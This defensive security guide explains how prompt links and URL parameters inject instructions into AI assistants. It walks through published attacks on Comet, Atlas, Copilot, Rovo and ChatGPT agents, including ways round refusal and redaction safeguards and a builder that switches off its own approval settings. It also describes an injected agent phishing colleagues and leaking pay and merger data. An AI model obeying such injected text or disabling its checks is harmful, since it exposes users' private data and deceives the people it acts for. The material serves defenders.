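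The prompt appeared in the conversation after the app sent it, so an attentive user might have spotted it. But Claude Desktop folded long messages, showing only the opening lines above a "show more" control. So the researchers began the prompt with a harmless request for a picture made of text characters, then added blank lines to push the rest below the fold.

Oasis Security had previously studied an attack that prefilled a prompt on Claude's website but still needed the user to press Enter. The researchers had hidden the malicious part of the prompt from view. So "prefill" in an inventory means that the user has to act before the prompt is sent, though they may not see all of it.

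Anthropic changed the desktop app to match the website. From version 1.1.2321, a `claude://` link fills in the prompt, but the user has to send it. Another researcher had independently reported the same flaw, which suggests it wasn't especially hard to find. A developer can look for such routes by checking which URL schemes each app registers on installation, then tracing the code that receives the link.

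### An AI browser

In an AI browser, the assistant is part of the program that opens links. In October 2025, LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet that became known as CometJacking. Comet treated part of a URL's parameters as instructions to its assistant. The attack worked whether the user clicked the link or another page silently redirected them to it, and it didn't need a web page with malicious content. Olejnik, a security researcher, says the `q` parameter carried the instruction and that clicking the link was equivalent to typing it.

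A second parameter, `collection`, affected where the assistant looked for its answer. In LayerX's tests, any value that Perplexity didn't recognize made the assistant read from the user's memory instead of searching the web. An attacker could therefore reach private data without knowing a valid value. This is why the fifth step of the inventory includes trying invalid values. The assistant should ignore a setting whose value it doesn't recognize, or refuse the link, and a tester can check this in a minute with a made-up word.

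The researchers used such links to copy email and calendar entries to their own server. LayerX reported the problem in late August 2025, but Perplexity saw no effect on security and marked the report "Not Applicable". The entry point exists whichever company is right about the danger, so a team can list it in an inventory before anyone has agreed on how harmful it is.

LayerX's account leaves some doubt about which code read the URL. In one passage LayerX says the browser did, and in another it says Perplexity's own feature for starting a conversation from a URL did. If that feature belonged to the website, the same link might also have started a prompt in an ordinary browser, though perhaps with fewer tools. A team with access to the code should be able to settle such a question, and should do so before deciding where to put a fix.

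### An address bar that also takes prompts

The address bar of OpenAI's Atlas browser accepts both web addresses and prompts for the assistant, so the browser has to decide which it has received. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, found that Atlas could treat text that looked like an address as a prompt. The text began like a normal link and contained a plausible domain, but a small formatting error made it an invalid address. Atlas then treated the whole string, including its embedded instructions, as a request from the user.

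In the demonstration, Atlas followed the embedded instructions and opened the website of NeuralTrust, the company where Jordà did the research. Jordà also describes more damaging uses, such as a prompt to delete files from the user's Google Drive, but presents them as examples of what an attacker could attempt, not as results. NeuralTrust confirmed and published the finding on the same day, 24 October 2025, so the report contains no response from OpenAI.

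The attack needs more help from the victim than a prompt link does. Jordà writes that the user "pastes or clicks" the string, but the worked example relies on pasting. A "Copy link" button on a web page copies the malformed address, and the user pastes it into the address bar without reading it closely. The user has then entered the prompt themselves, so a check on which website sent it would find none. The column for who can reach the address bar should therefore include anyone who can get text onto the user's clipboard.

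Jordà recommends that a browser refuse an ambiguous address and never silently treat it as a prompt. The user would choose between navigating and asking. This is somewhat less convenient, since people like a combined bar because they don't have to choose. The browser might keep most of that convenience with a narrower rule, showing an error only when the text starts like a web address but isn't a valid one.

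### A filled-in inventory

Suppose the developers of assistant.example have followed the five steps. Their product has a website, a desktop app, a browser extension and a version that partner companies can embed in their own pages. The file names and results below are fictional.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Prefill or auto-run | Other settings | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/?q=` on the chat page | anyone who can get Ana to open a link; browser menus; her search shortcut | auto-run | model, web search | `web/chat/start.js` |
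| `/agents/new?prompt=` | anyone who can get Ana to open a link | prefill | template, which selects tools | `web/agents/new.js` |
| `assistant-app://new?q=` | any page, document or message with a link that opens the app | prefill | none | `desktop/links.js` |
| Message from a page that embeds the chat | partner sites on an approved list | auto-run | model | `web/embed/listen.js` |
| Search box in the browser extension | Ana, including with text that someone else got her to paste | runs after Enter | web search | `extension/search.js` |
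| `/welcome?task=` | anyone who can get Ana to open a link | auto-run | template, which turns on the mail connector | `server/onboarding.py` |

The developers had forgotten the last route. Two years ago the company sent new users an email with a button labeled "Plan my week", which opened `/welcome` with a short task in the address. The emails stopped, but the address still works. No help page mentions it, and a search for code that reads `q` doesn't find it, because the server takes the text from `task` and passes it to the chat page after Ana logs in. Someone found it only by listing everything that calls the function for sending messages.

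`/welcome` is more dangerous than the route in the first row. Both automatically run a stranger's text, but `/welcome` also lets the stranger pick a template that turns on Ana's mail connector. It is also the easiest to fix, because the team can delete it. The access logs show no legitimate visits in the past year.

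## Working out what one click can reach

An inventory of entry points lists the places where a stranger's text can start a prompt. How much harm that prompt can do depends on the assistant's tools and on what the page does with the model's answer. For each route that auto-runs, a developer can write down:

- what the prompt can read
- what it can change
- what it can make permanent, so that it still has an effect after the user closes the tab
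- what it can send out, and who could receive it

The developer then looks for a path from private data to an outsider. For assistant.example, the result might look like this:

| Route | Read | Change | Make permanent | Send out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/?q=` | memories, web pages, and mail if Ana has switched the connector on | nothing in other accounts | memories | any text, in a web address that the assistant fetches |
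| `/welcome?task=` | memories, web pages and mail | nothing in other accounts | memories | any text, in a web address that the assistant fetches |
| Message from a page that embeds the chat | memories | nothing in other accounts | memories | nothing |

Both `/?q=` and `/welcome` can expose Ana's mail to an outsider in a few steps, because the assistant can put a line of it in a web address and fetch that address. Neither route can change anything in another account.

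A prompt in the embedded chat can save a memory that the main chat will use in a later conversation, when it can read mail and fetch web pages. Checking the embedded chat alone would miss this risk, because it has no mail connector and cannot fetch pages. The search for a path therefore has to include the effects of any lasting change on later conversations.

### The lethal trifecta

*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from programmer Simon Willison's blog, offers a quicker way to spot such a path. An assistant has the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker who can get instructions into the untrusted content can make such an assistant leak the data. An auto-running prompt link supplies the untrusted content by itself, so the reviewer only has to check whether the assistant can read private data and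 send information out.

Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable protection, because an attacker will eventually find the 1 percent of attempts that a filter misses. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful.

Data can leave through features that people don't think of as ways to send it, so finding every route can be difficult. Willison describes an attack on the workplace software Notion, whose assistant had a search tool that accepted whole web addresses as queries. Instructions hidden in a PDF could make the assistant put client data in an address and send it out as a search. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. An email could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened the email, the request for an image could carry data to an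 attacker.

The trifecta is a test for data theft. It doesn't flag an assistant that can save false memories or delete files but can't send anything out, so the lists above also cover what the assistant can change and whether those changes are permanent.

### Enter, Evade, Escape

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) divides an attack into three steps. In "Enter", text that should be data becomes an instruction. In "Evade", the attacker gets past the safeguards, and in "Escape", the data leaves. Varonis presents this scheme partly as a response to the trifecta, arguing that an attack doesn't always require an assistant with direct internet access.

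That contrast is weaker than Varonis suggests, because Willison also counts an image loaded by the user's browser as a way for data to leave. The more useful difference is the "Evade" step. The trifecta describes what an assistant has, so a team can apply it to a design before anyone writes code. Varonis's scheme follows one attack step by step, so the reviewer has to name each safeguard and find out exactly what it covers. In the attacks on Copilot, the safeguards worked, but each covered less than it needed to.

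### A safeguard that covered one request

Reprompt, an attack Varonis published in January 2026, targeted Copilot Personal through its `q` parameter. It needed no connectors because Copilot already had access to the user's name and location, its stored memories and past conversations, and the attack could send this data out by having Copilot fetch web addresses.

Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to fetch an address without a good reason, and when it did fetch one, it might first remove sensitive data from it. Varonis got around the refusals by presenting the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird, in which Copilot had to work out the address before it could see the picture. To get around the removal, Varonis told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address on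 the first attempt but left it in on the second. Varonis concluded that the safeguard applied only to the initial web request, and guessed that Microsoft had limited it to improve performance.

The researchers also used the link to tell Copilot to follow whatever instructions it found at the address. Their server could then answer each request from Copilot with a new instruction. They asked in turn for the user's local time, their location, everything Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. Someone who inspected the link afterwards would have found only the opening instructions, and software monitoring the victim's computer would not have detected the later ones. As in CoSnitch, closing the tab did not stop the attack.

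An attacker could take only data that Copilot Personal could read, although Varonis writes that there was no limit to the amount or type. The attacker didn't need to know in advance what Copilot could read, because the server could base each question on the previous answer.

Several changes could have stopped or limited this attack. If Copilot had put the text in the input box and waited, nothing would have happened until the user pressed Enter. Applying the removal safeguard to every request would have protected any data it recognized as sensitive. If Copilot had treated the server's replies as information, not instructions, the attacker could have used only the questions in the original link, though those could still have leaked something. Varonis reports that Microsoft patched the attack but doesn't say what the patch changed.

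### An image that loaded too early

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on an assistant that seemed to have no exit. Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search finds emails, meetings and files within a company. It could not reach the internet, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools would have left the "send out" column empty. The attack got data out through the page that displayed the answer:

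1. The victim opened a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot ran the text in `q`, which told it to find an email, take the subject line and put it in the address of an image.
2. Copilot streamed its answer, meaning that the page displayed each piece as it arrived. Microsoft's safeguard marked the answer as code, so that the browser would show an image tag as text instead of loading the image. But the page applied the marking only once the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image.
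3. The page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load things, would have blocked an image from the attacker's server. It allowed Bing, which has a feature that searches by image and accepts the image's address as a parameter. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address with the subject line in it. The policy didn't apply to that fetch because it came from Bing and not from the browser.

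According to Varonis, the attack needed all of these weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. Waiting for the user to submit `q` would have prevented the search. Neutralizing each piece of the answer before displaying it would have prevented the image request, and removing Bing from the policy would have blocked the request in the browser.

Removing Bing from the permitted sites is the narrowest of these fixes, because an attacker could look for another permitted site that fetches addresses on request. Neutralizing the answer as it arrives stops every attacker from sending data out through images, including one who hides instructions in an email that Copilot reads during an ordinary search. Waiting for the user would not help against such an email, but it would also stop links with other aims, such as misleading the user with a false answer.

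The published attack stole an email's subject line, which can be enough to break into another account because some services put a one-time login code there. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as at risk. This is a reasonable inference from the victim's permissions, since Copilot could search whatever the victim could open.

### Whether the click counts

Microsoft gave SearchLeak the identifier CVE-2026-42824 in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, but ratings of its severity differ. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it "Critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, scored it 7.5, which is high.

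The two scores differ in a single entry. Microsoft recorded that the attack requires user interaction, and the NVD recorded that it does not. For a flaw like this one, CVSS 3.1 adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. The impact is 3.595 in both cases, because an attacker could read a great deal but could not alter or disable anything. The ease of attack is a product of several weights, and the one for user interaction is 0.62 if the attack needs it and 0.85 if it doesn't:

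- With the click: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835, and 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.
- Without the click: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, and 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

SearchLeak did need a click, so 6.5 is the better-supported score. The NVD may have lacked information when it scored the flaw. According to the change log in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the NVD added its score on 8 June, a week before Varonis published the details. Microsoft's one-sentence description at the time didn't mention a link. In other cases NIST does count clicks. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence* (2025), which compares its scores with those of a security company, includes a flaw for which NIST marked interaction as "Required" and the company had marked it as unnecessary. NIST gave browsing, link clicking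 or file interaction as the reason. Still, Microsoft's entry had already recorded the need for interaction, so the NVD's analysts had some reason to suspect a click.

The timing also helps explain the conflicting press reports. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the NVD record from 5 June, contains only Microsoft's score of 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the NVD entry also shows 6.5, which was true before 8 June. Both scores appear in The Hacker News's *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026).

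Microsoft's own record labels SearchLeak "Critical", though Expert Insights attributes the label to Varonis. The label comes from a separate severity scale, and Microsoft publishes a version of it for AI systems. Under that version, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is "Critical" if it needs no interaction and "Important" if it needs one or more clicks. By that rule, SearchLeak should have been "Important". Microsoft calls the scale a guideline and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may be why it chose the higher label.

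Whether a severity score takes the click into account can decide how soon a flaw gets attention. A team that deals first with flaws scored 7.0 or above would have treated SearchLeak as urgent under the NVD's score but not under Microsoft's. The click is an obstacle because the attacker has to reach the victim and persuade them to open the link. But it is a smaller obstacle than usual when the link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, because the common advice to check the domain doesn't help.

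CVSS 3.1 also treats user interaction the same whether the user only opens a link or also has to read a prefilled prompt and press Enter. Version 4.0 separates "passive" interaction, where the user does little, from "active" interaction, where the user takes specific, conscious steps with the attacker's material; CERT/CC's *User Interaction* reproduces the definitions. An auto-running link would probably count as passive and a prefilled prompt as active, so a team that replaced auto-run with prefill could see the improvement in the score.

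The prompt's reach may affect the score more than the click does. If SearchLeak had also let the attacker alter the victim's data freely, its CVSS 3.1 score with the click would have been 8.1 instead of 6.5. That 1.6-point difference is larger than the 1.0 point in dispute between Microsoft and the NVD.

### Connectors and a research agent

Rovo is the AI assistant of Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. In August 2026 Varonis described an attack on Rovo through a URL parameter named `rovoChatPrompt`. The link didn't have to identify the victim's company, because Atlassian redirected victims to their default organization if the address had no organization ID.

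RovoBlast belongs among the auto-run cases, though Varonis's wording leaves some doubt about whether the prompt ran by itself. Varonis describes the parameter as running automatically but also writes of a "pre-filled prompt" that appears in the chat. The researcher loacker's disclosure on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws, is clearer. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker writes that Rovo treated the text as a genuine question and executed it when a logged-in user opened the link. The steps for reproducing the attack are to open the link and then look for the stolen data in the server's log, with no keypress in between. loacker also writes that after Atlassian's fix the links no longer "auto-execute" the attacker's instructions.

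To find out what the prompt could read, the Varonis researchers asked Rovo for its data sources. Its list included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases and uploaded files, and companies can connect more than 50 platforms. The researchers also asked about its tools and found one, ResearchAgent, that could browse arbitrary websites in several steps without further input. Rovo therefore had access to a company's internal documents and a way to contact any server. Asking an assistant about itself is a quick way to start working out what a click can reach, but developers should check the answer against the code.

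In the demonstration, a link made Rovo send a private API key from a Confluence page to the researcher's server. loacker reports that the technique also worked on data in Jira and in connected accounts such as SharePoint and Outlook. Varonis and loacker differ slightly on how much evasion this took. Varonis calls Rovo's guardrails "almost non-existent", whereas loacker describes getting past them by wording the request as help with identifying an image. The prompt resembled the one in Reprompt, and both involved a bird.

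A company using Rovo could have weakened the attack without waiting for Atlassian. Disconnecting Outlook and SharePoint would have kept the attack from reaching them, though the API key in Confluence would have remained exposed. Disabling the research agent would have removed one way to send data out, but a reviewer would have had to check whether Rovo could still fetch an image without it. Only Atlassian could stop the link from running the prompt, and customers could not fully uninstall Rovo.

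### A link that built an agent

AgentForger, which Zenity Labs published in July 2026, reached further than these attacks because its link opened a tool for making agents. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents can use a person's Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams accounts, and can run on a schedule. A user makes one by describing it in a conversation with a builder, which sets it up. The user would normally review the configuration, connect the accounts, decide which actions need approval, test the agent in a preview and publish it.

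The malicious link had two parameters. `template_name` selected a ready-made starting point called "Chief of Staff", which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes as producing a more powerful and flexible agent than other templates. `initial_assistant_prompt` contained the instructions, which the builder ran when the page loaded. The victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have authorized at least one connector. After the click, the builder worked through the attacker's list:

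1. It created an agent from the template and named it "TASK Mail Operator".
2. It attached accounts that the victim had already connected, including Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Teams. The prompt told it to skip any account that would need a new authorization, so no consent screen appeared.
3. It changed the approval setting for Outlook. By default, the agent had to ask before any action that wrote something, such as sending an email. The builder switched this from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
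4. It published the agent and gave it several hourly schedules with staggered start times, so that the agent ran every five minutes.
5. It started the preview. A user might expect a preview to be a rehearsal, but this one ran the agent on the victim's real accounts, with the approvals already off.

Through the prompt, an attacker could read mail, files and chats, change the accounts and the agent's settings, keep the agent running by scheduling it, and email data out. None of this required breaking into anything. The builder has to be able to do all of it for the user, and the link let the attacker give the instructions instead.

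Zenity Labs writes that the victim has no indication that anything is happening. That is truer of the scheduled runs than of the first few minutes, when the builder was running in the tab the victim had just opened. A victim who watched that tab could have noticed, but to stop the attack they would have had to understand what they were seeing, then find and delete the published agent.

### Approvals that a prompt can switch off

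Zenity Labs identifies two causes: the builder ran text from a link without asking the user, and the same text could change the settings meant to restrain it.

An approval setting is meant to interrupt risky requests. If a prompt can also change the setting, the attacker needs only one more sentence, placed before the risky request. The assistant first makes a call to turn approvals off, which it is allowed to do, and then a call to send an email, which no longer needs approval. Each call follows the rules in force at that moment, so no check fails. A stricter default doesn't help, since "Always ask" was already the default.

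A setting can protect against prompts only if no prompt can change it. Users can still change it themselves, as long as they do so on a settings page that doesn't take commands from the model. The approval step in llama-server meets this condition because the user chooses "once" or "always" by clicking. A stranger's prompt can therefore exploit an "always" only if the user has already chosen it. If an assistant can operate a browser, its developers also have to stop it from opening its own settings page and clicking there.

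When working out what one click can reach, a developer should treat any safeguard that a prompt can switch off as already off. This also applies to less obvious controls, such as a list of permitted recipients that the assistant can edit, or a saved memory that it accepts as standing permission to send mail.

Changing one part of the builder would have limited AgentForger in different ways:

| Change | Effect on the attack |
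|---|---|
| The builder waits for the user to send the prompt | No agent, unless the user presses Enter |
| No prompt can change approval settings | The agent exists and can read, but needs approval before it emails anything out |
| Schedules need the user's confirmation | The preview still runs once, but the agent doesn't wake up again |
| The preview is a rehearsal on invented data | Nothing happens at once, but the schedule starts the agent within minutes |

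Fixing only the preview would have helped least. Protecting the approval setting would have blocked the route the data took out, even if someone later found another way to start the builder.

### Orders by email

In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the running agent had instructions to look in the victim's mailbox for emails from the attacker whose subject began with "TASK", carry out the task in each and email back the results. The attacker could therefore keep giving it new tasks without another click. A check on prompt links would have come too late to stop these tasks, because they arrived as ordinary email.

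One email asked for a map of the organization. The agent searched mail, chat, shared files and calendars and returned a report on people, roles, active projects and recurring meetings. Another email asked the agent to find anything important in the company's files and email. The agent sent back the terms of a planned merger or acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned a revenue shortfall and job cuts, and a list of all employees with their pay. Because the agent did the searching, the attacker didn't need to know what to look for or where.

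A search of Slack turned up passwords, which could have opened accounts that the agent couldn't reach. Zenity Labs worded the search request as a graded technical challenge, with the agent acting as a data leak prevention system. This wording suggests the researchers expected the model to refuse a plain request, although they don't report whether it did.

The agent also wrote to other people in the victim's name. It sent colleagues a Teams message asking them to confirm their login details on a fake Microsoft page. The researchers tested a phishing message in Slack, a request to approve a $242,500 bank transfer, and a calendar invitation that included an outsider. Such messages are more convincing than an email from a stranger because they come from a colleague's real account.

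These results show that the agent could do each task at least once, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it would do them. The published tasks are numbered as high as 13, but Zenity Labs shows only some of them and doesn't report how many attempts failed. The bank transfer was a lure that the agent prepared, and the researchers don't claim that anyone approved it or that money moved.

### Demonstrations and real use

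Researchers carried out all four of these attacks, and neither Varonis nor Zenity Labs reports a victim outside its tests. Microsoft lists SearchLeak as not exploited, and The Next Web reports that the company has no evidence of malicious use. The GitHub repository that CVEfeed lists as a public exploit for SearchLeak is a Chinese-language archive of technology newsletters that mentions the flaw.

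The absence of known victims is only moderate evidence that nobody used these attacks. A prompt link leads to a genuine site, and the assistant then acts under the victim's name, so the activity looks much like ordinary use. The company running the assistant can investigate more easily, because the text in a URL parameter normally reaches its servers and may remain in its logs. In its record, Microsoft doesn't explain how it concluded that nobody had exploited SearchLeak.

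There is firm evidence that companies have used such links for a different purpose, to try to get their names into assistants' memories. Microsoft studied "Summarize with AI" links from 31 of these companies in February 2026. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy for assistants to store.

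Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department could use them without knowing anything about prompt injection, which helps explain why unrelated companies used such similar wording.

The study counts attempts rather than successes, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. The count may be low, because the link behind a web page button appears in email traffic only if someone emails it.

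These prompts only have to write to memory. They don't need private data or a way to send data out, so checking for the lethal trifecta would miss an assistant that is open to them, even though this use of prompt links has the best evidence. A reviewer would find the problem in the "make permanent" column.

The study provides little evidence about whether anyone has used prompt links to steal data. Microsoft has published queries that companies can use to search their own email, Teams messages and records of clicked links. The queries decode the `q` or `prompt` parameter of links to well-known assistants and search for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". A link with instructions to copy an email into a web address might contain none of those words. A team with its own assistant could search its access logs more broadly, checking every parameter in its inventory for web addresses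 or mentions of mail.

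## Telling where a prompt came from

The developers of assistant.example can delete `/welcome`, but they want to keep `/?q=` because Ana uses it to search from her address bar. They need a rule that lets her searches run automatically but not prompts from a stranger's link to the same address. Such a rule, called an origin gate, uses where a prompt came from to determine whether it may run by itself or use tools. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in 2025.

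### OpenAI's gate for ChatGPT

Tenable told OpenAI on 15 April 2025 that ChatGPT ran the text in `q` as soon as the page opened. OpenAI's first fix had reached all users by 30 April, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. Two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI announced a second fix on 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish. It consisted of an improved check on web addresses in ChatGPT's answers and "auto-submit protections based on the sec-fetch-site header".

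The first part concerns outgoing data. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), a longer account of seven weaknesses in ChatGPT, describes the check and how the researchers got around it. The check tested most web addresses for safety before ChatGPT displayed them, and it always accepted bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed sites. The researchers got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet, then had ChatGPT spell out private text with the matching addresses, using five for the word "Hello". A stricter check makes this kind of theft harder, but it doesn't stop a link from running a prompt or planting a memory.

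The second part is the origin gate. Tenable names the signal it uses, Sec-Fetch-Site, but discloses little else. Sec-Fetch-Site has four possible values, and Tenable doesn't say which ones stop a prompt from running. It also doesn't say whether a stopped prompt stays in the input box or disappears, or whether the link can still choose the model. Tenable's timeline ends with OpenAI's announcement and mentions no retest, which matters because the first fix had failed after OpenAI released it to everyone. In November Tenable wrote that several of its seven findings still worked in ChatGPT 5, but didn't say whether the link was one of them.

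A developer who wants to copy OpenAI's gate therefore has to work out the rule from the header.

### How a browser sets Sec-Fetch-Site

Sec-Fetch-Site describes how the page that started a request relates to the address requested. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a draft from the organization that develops web standards, defines its four values:

- `same-origin`: a page on the same origin started the request.
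- `same-site`: a page with a different origin but the same registrable domain started it. The registrable domain is the part of a name that an owner registers, so help.assistant.example and assistant.example share one.
- `cross-site`: a page on some other site started it, such as mail.example.
- `none`: no web page started it. The user typed the address or clicked a bookmark, for example.

The browser first sets the value to `same-origin`. If the user caused the request directly through the browser's own controls, it changes the value to `none`. Otherwise, it compares the page that started the request with every address in the chain of redirects and keeps the most distant relationship it finds. For example, if a page on assistant.example links to short.example, which redirects back to assistant.example, the last request is `cross-site` because the chain passed through another site. For the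 same reason, an attacker can't disguise a link from mail.example by sending it through a redirect on the assistant's server.

A request marked `none` stays `none` through redirects. W3C recommends this for people who paste short links into the address bar. The source code of Chromium (2019), the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, does the same, sending `none` at every step if no page started the request. If Ana pastes a stranger's short link, the assistant receives `none` with a prompt she has never seen.

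These rules cover server redirects. When a page's script opens another address, the browser makes a new request and treats that page as the initiator. The login redirect that gets around Strict cookies therefore also turns a `cross-site` request into a `same-origin` one. The server has to read the header when the link first arrives, because the request that later sends the chat message is `same-origin` wherever the prompt came from.

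Scripts on a web page can't set or change the header, because browsers reserve every header name that begins with `Sec-`. An attacker's own program can send any value, but it doesn't have Ana's session cookie, so it can't act in her account.

According to Web Platform DX's *Fetch metadata request headers*, Chrome and Edge have sent the full set of these headers since February 2020, Firefox since July 2021 and Safari since March 2023. Older browsers may not send them. Current browsers also omit them over unencrypted HTTP, unless the address is on the user's own machine. If someone hosts an assistant on one computer at home and opens it over plain HTTP from another, the server gets none of these headers and can't tell anything from their absence.

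Web frameworks are starting to use these headers too. Lock writes in *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers* that .NET 11, Microsoft's development platform, will use them to simplify its CSRF protection. Developers should check whether .NET 11 makes the same exception for followed links as OWASP's policy does.

### A click also counts as user activation

Browsers also send a header called Sec-Fetch-User, but it is the same for Ana's search and her click on a stranger's link. Its only value is `?1`, and browsers send it when the user triggers a page request with a click or a keypress. MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User* gives a clicked link as its example, and Chromium's tests check for the same `?1` when the user types an address.

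Browsers omit the `Sec-Fetch-User` header when a page redirects a visitor without a click, as in the silent version of CometJacking. A gate could treat the missing header as a warning, but this would add little because the request is already marked `cross-site`. An attacker who needs the header's `?1` value can also get the visitor to click a button that opens the link.

### Nine ways to reach the assistant

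The table below lists what the server at assistant.example receives when Ana arrives by each route with the same question about unread emails. When she arrives through the app, the app receives the address, and the server may receive no page request.

| Route | Signal received | What it proves | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address-bar search | `none` | No web page started the request | Specification; Chromium tests a typed address |
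| Bookmark | `none` | No web page started the request; the saved prompt may still be a stranger's | Specification |
| Link on another site | `cross-site` | The request came from another site or passed through one | Specification; shared browser tests |
| Link in webmail at mail.example | `cross-site` | The request came from another site or passed through one | Follows from the specification |
| Link in a desktop mail program | `none` | Nothing about who wrote the prompt | Firefox and Chromium; unconfirmed for Safari |
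| QR code scanned with a phone's camera app | probably `none` | Nothing about who wrote the prompt | Unconfirmed, especially for Android |
| Link on help.assistant.example | `same-site` | A page under the same registrable domain started the request | Specification |
| Link in a shared chat on assistant.example | `same-origin` | A page on the assistant's origin started the request; anyone may have written the chat | Specification |
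| `assistant-app://new?q=` | no header | Nothing | Follows from how operating systems open apps |

The webmail row depends on who runs the webmail. If Ana read her mail at mail.assistant.example, the same link would arrive as `same-site`. For instance, Gmail and Gemini both have addresses under google.com. A company that offers both mail and an assistant can't treat `same-site` as a sign that its own staff wrote the link.

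A help forum on a subdomain raises the same problem. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11326* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that made some privileged functions available to any page under openai.com. An attacker who got a script into forum.openai.com could read the user's browsing history and open or close tabs. OpenAI fixed this by restricting the functions to pages under chatgpt.com. The assistant's developers could likewise accept `same-origin` and refuse `same-site`, but people who follow a prompt link from the help pages would then need an extra keypress.

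Hostile text can also appear on the assistant's own origin, as in the shared chat, and there the header gives no warning.

In Chromium's tests, reloading a page or going back to it sends the value from the original visit. A stranger's link that arrived as `cross-site` should therefore still be `cross-site` when Ana reloads the page, so reloading can't accidentally turn it into a trusted request. But if she copies the address and pastes it into a new tab, the value becomes `none`.

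Browser extensions and the Firefox menu that sends selected text to a chatbot are missing from the table, and each needs its own tests. Mozilla's source code gives `none` to requests that the browser itself issues, but this doesn't establish that the menu's requests are among them. For extensions, W3C leaves the details to browser makers. In 2021, a commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker found that a request from an extension's script was `same-origin` in Firefox and `none` in Chrome. A team whose users search through an extension should record the value in each browser before choosing which values to allow.

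### A link in a desktop mail program looks like a search

If Ana opens her colleague's link in webmail, the server receives `cross-site`. If she opens it from a desktop mail program, the program hands the address to her browser, and the server receives `none`, as it does when she searches from her address bar. The server can't distinguish the mail-program link from the search, because both requests also carry her cookie and `?1`, and on a desktop computer neither normally has a Referer header.

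Firefox briefly distinguished links opened from other apps by marking them `cross-site`. It did this in version 90, the first to send these headers by default. Chromium used `none` for such links. In *Firefox 90 opens urls from third-party apps with Sec-Fetch-Site*, smonsarr.junk reported Firefox's behavior as a bug, arguing that a request from another app has no earlier site to be "cross" from. A colleague added that the change had broken Scenari, an open-source system for editing documents, because its desktop apps often open links in the browser and its servers refused all `cross-site` requests by default.

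A Mozilla reviewer agreed that such links resembled typed addresses. Another developer objected that clicking a link in a chat app is no different from clicking it in the same message on the service's website. Mozilla still changed the value to `none` in Firefox 92.

The objection is right for an origin gate, because the same person wrote the link in both cases and Ana has read the same amount of it. The argument for `none` was mostly about compatibility, and that was not decisive, because the Scenari developer offered to change the servers to accept page requests from other sites. But a gate has to work with the value browsers send today.

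Information about where a link came from can be lost before the browser receives the address. On Linux, many programs open links with a tool called xdg-open. In *xdg-open bypassing SameSite=Strict*, mingijung (2025) reported that the browser then behaves as though the user had typed the address, so it attaches even SameSite=Strict cookies. Šijanec (2025) replied with a test on Windows 11, in which Firefox and Edge also attached these cookies when a link was opened from WordPad. Šijanec did not measure the Sec-Fetch-Site header, so the test is only indirect evidence about it.

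McVittie (2025), another participant in the discussion, explained that fixing xdg-open alone would be incomplete because many Linux programs open links by other means. One common function for opening links accepts only the address, and the Linux rules for passing an address to another program define no way to mark it as untrusted. These rules apply to any scheme, so an app that registers `assistant-app://` receives no record of the sender either. Tenable's *CVE-2025-52968*, an entry for the xdg-open problem, notes that the classification is disputed because programs typically don't tell xdg-open whether the user typed the address or it came from untrusted content.

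McVittie favored making browsers treat such addresses as untrusted unless the calling program requests more trust. That would suit an origin gate but inconvenience people elsewhere. A message archived by Openwall (2025) describes a small program that opens links this way, so the site doesn't receive Strict cookies. Its author points out that this would break many legitimate uses. For example, a user who follows a link in a genuine email from a web application could appear to be logged out. As of June 2025, browser makers were discussing the problem but hadn't settled on a fix.

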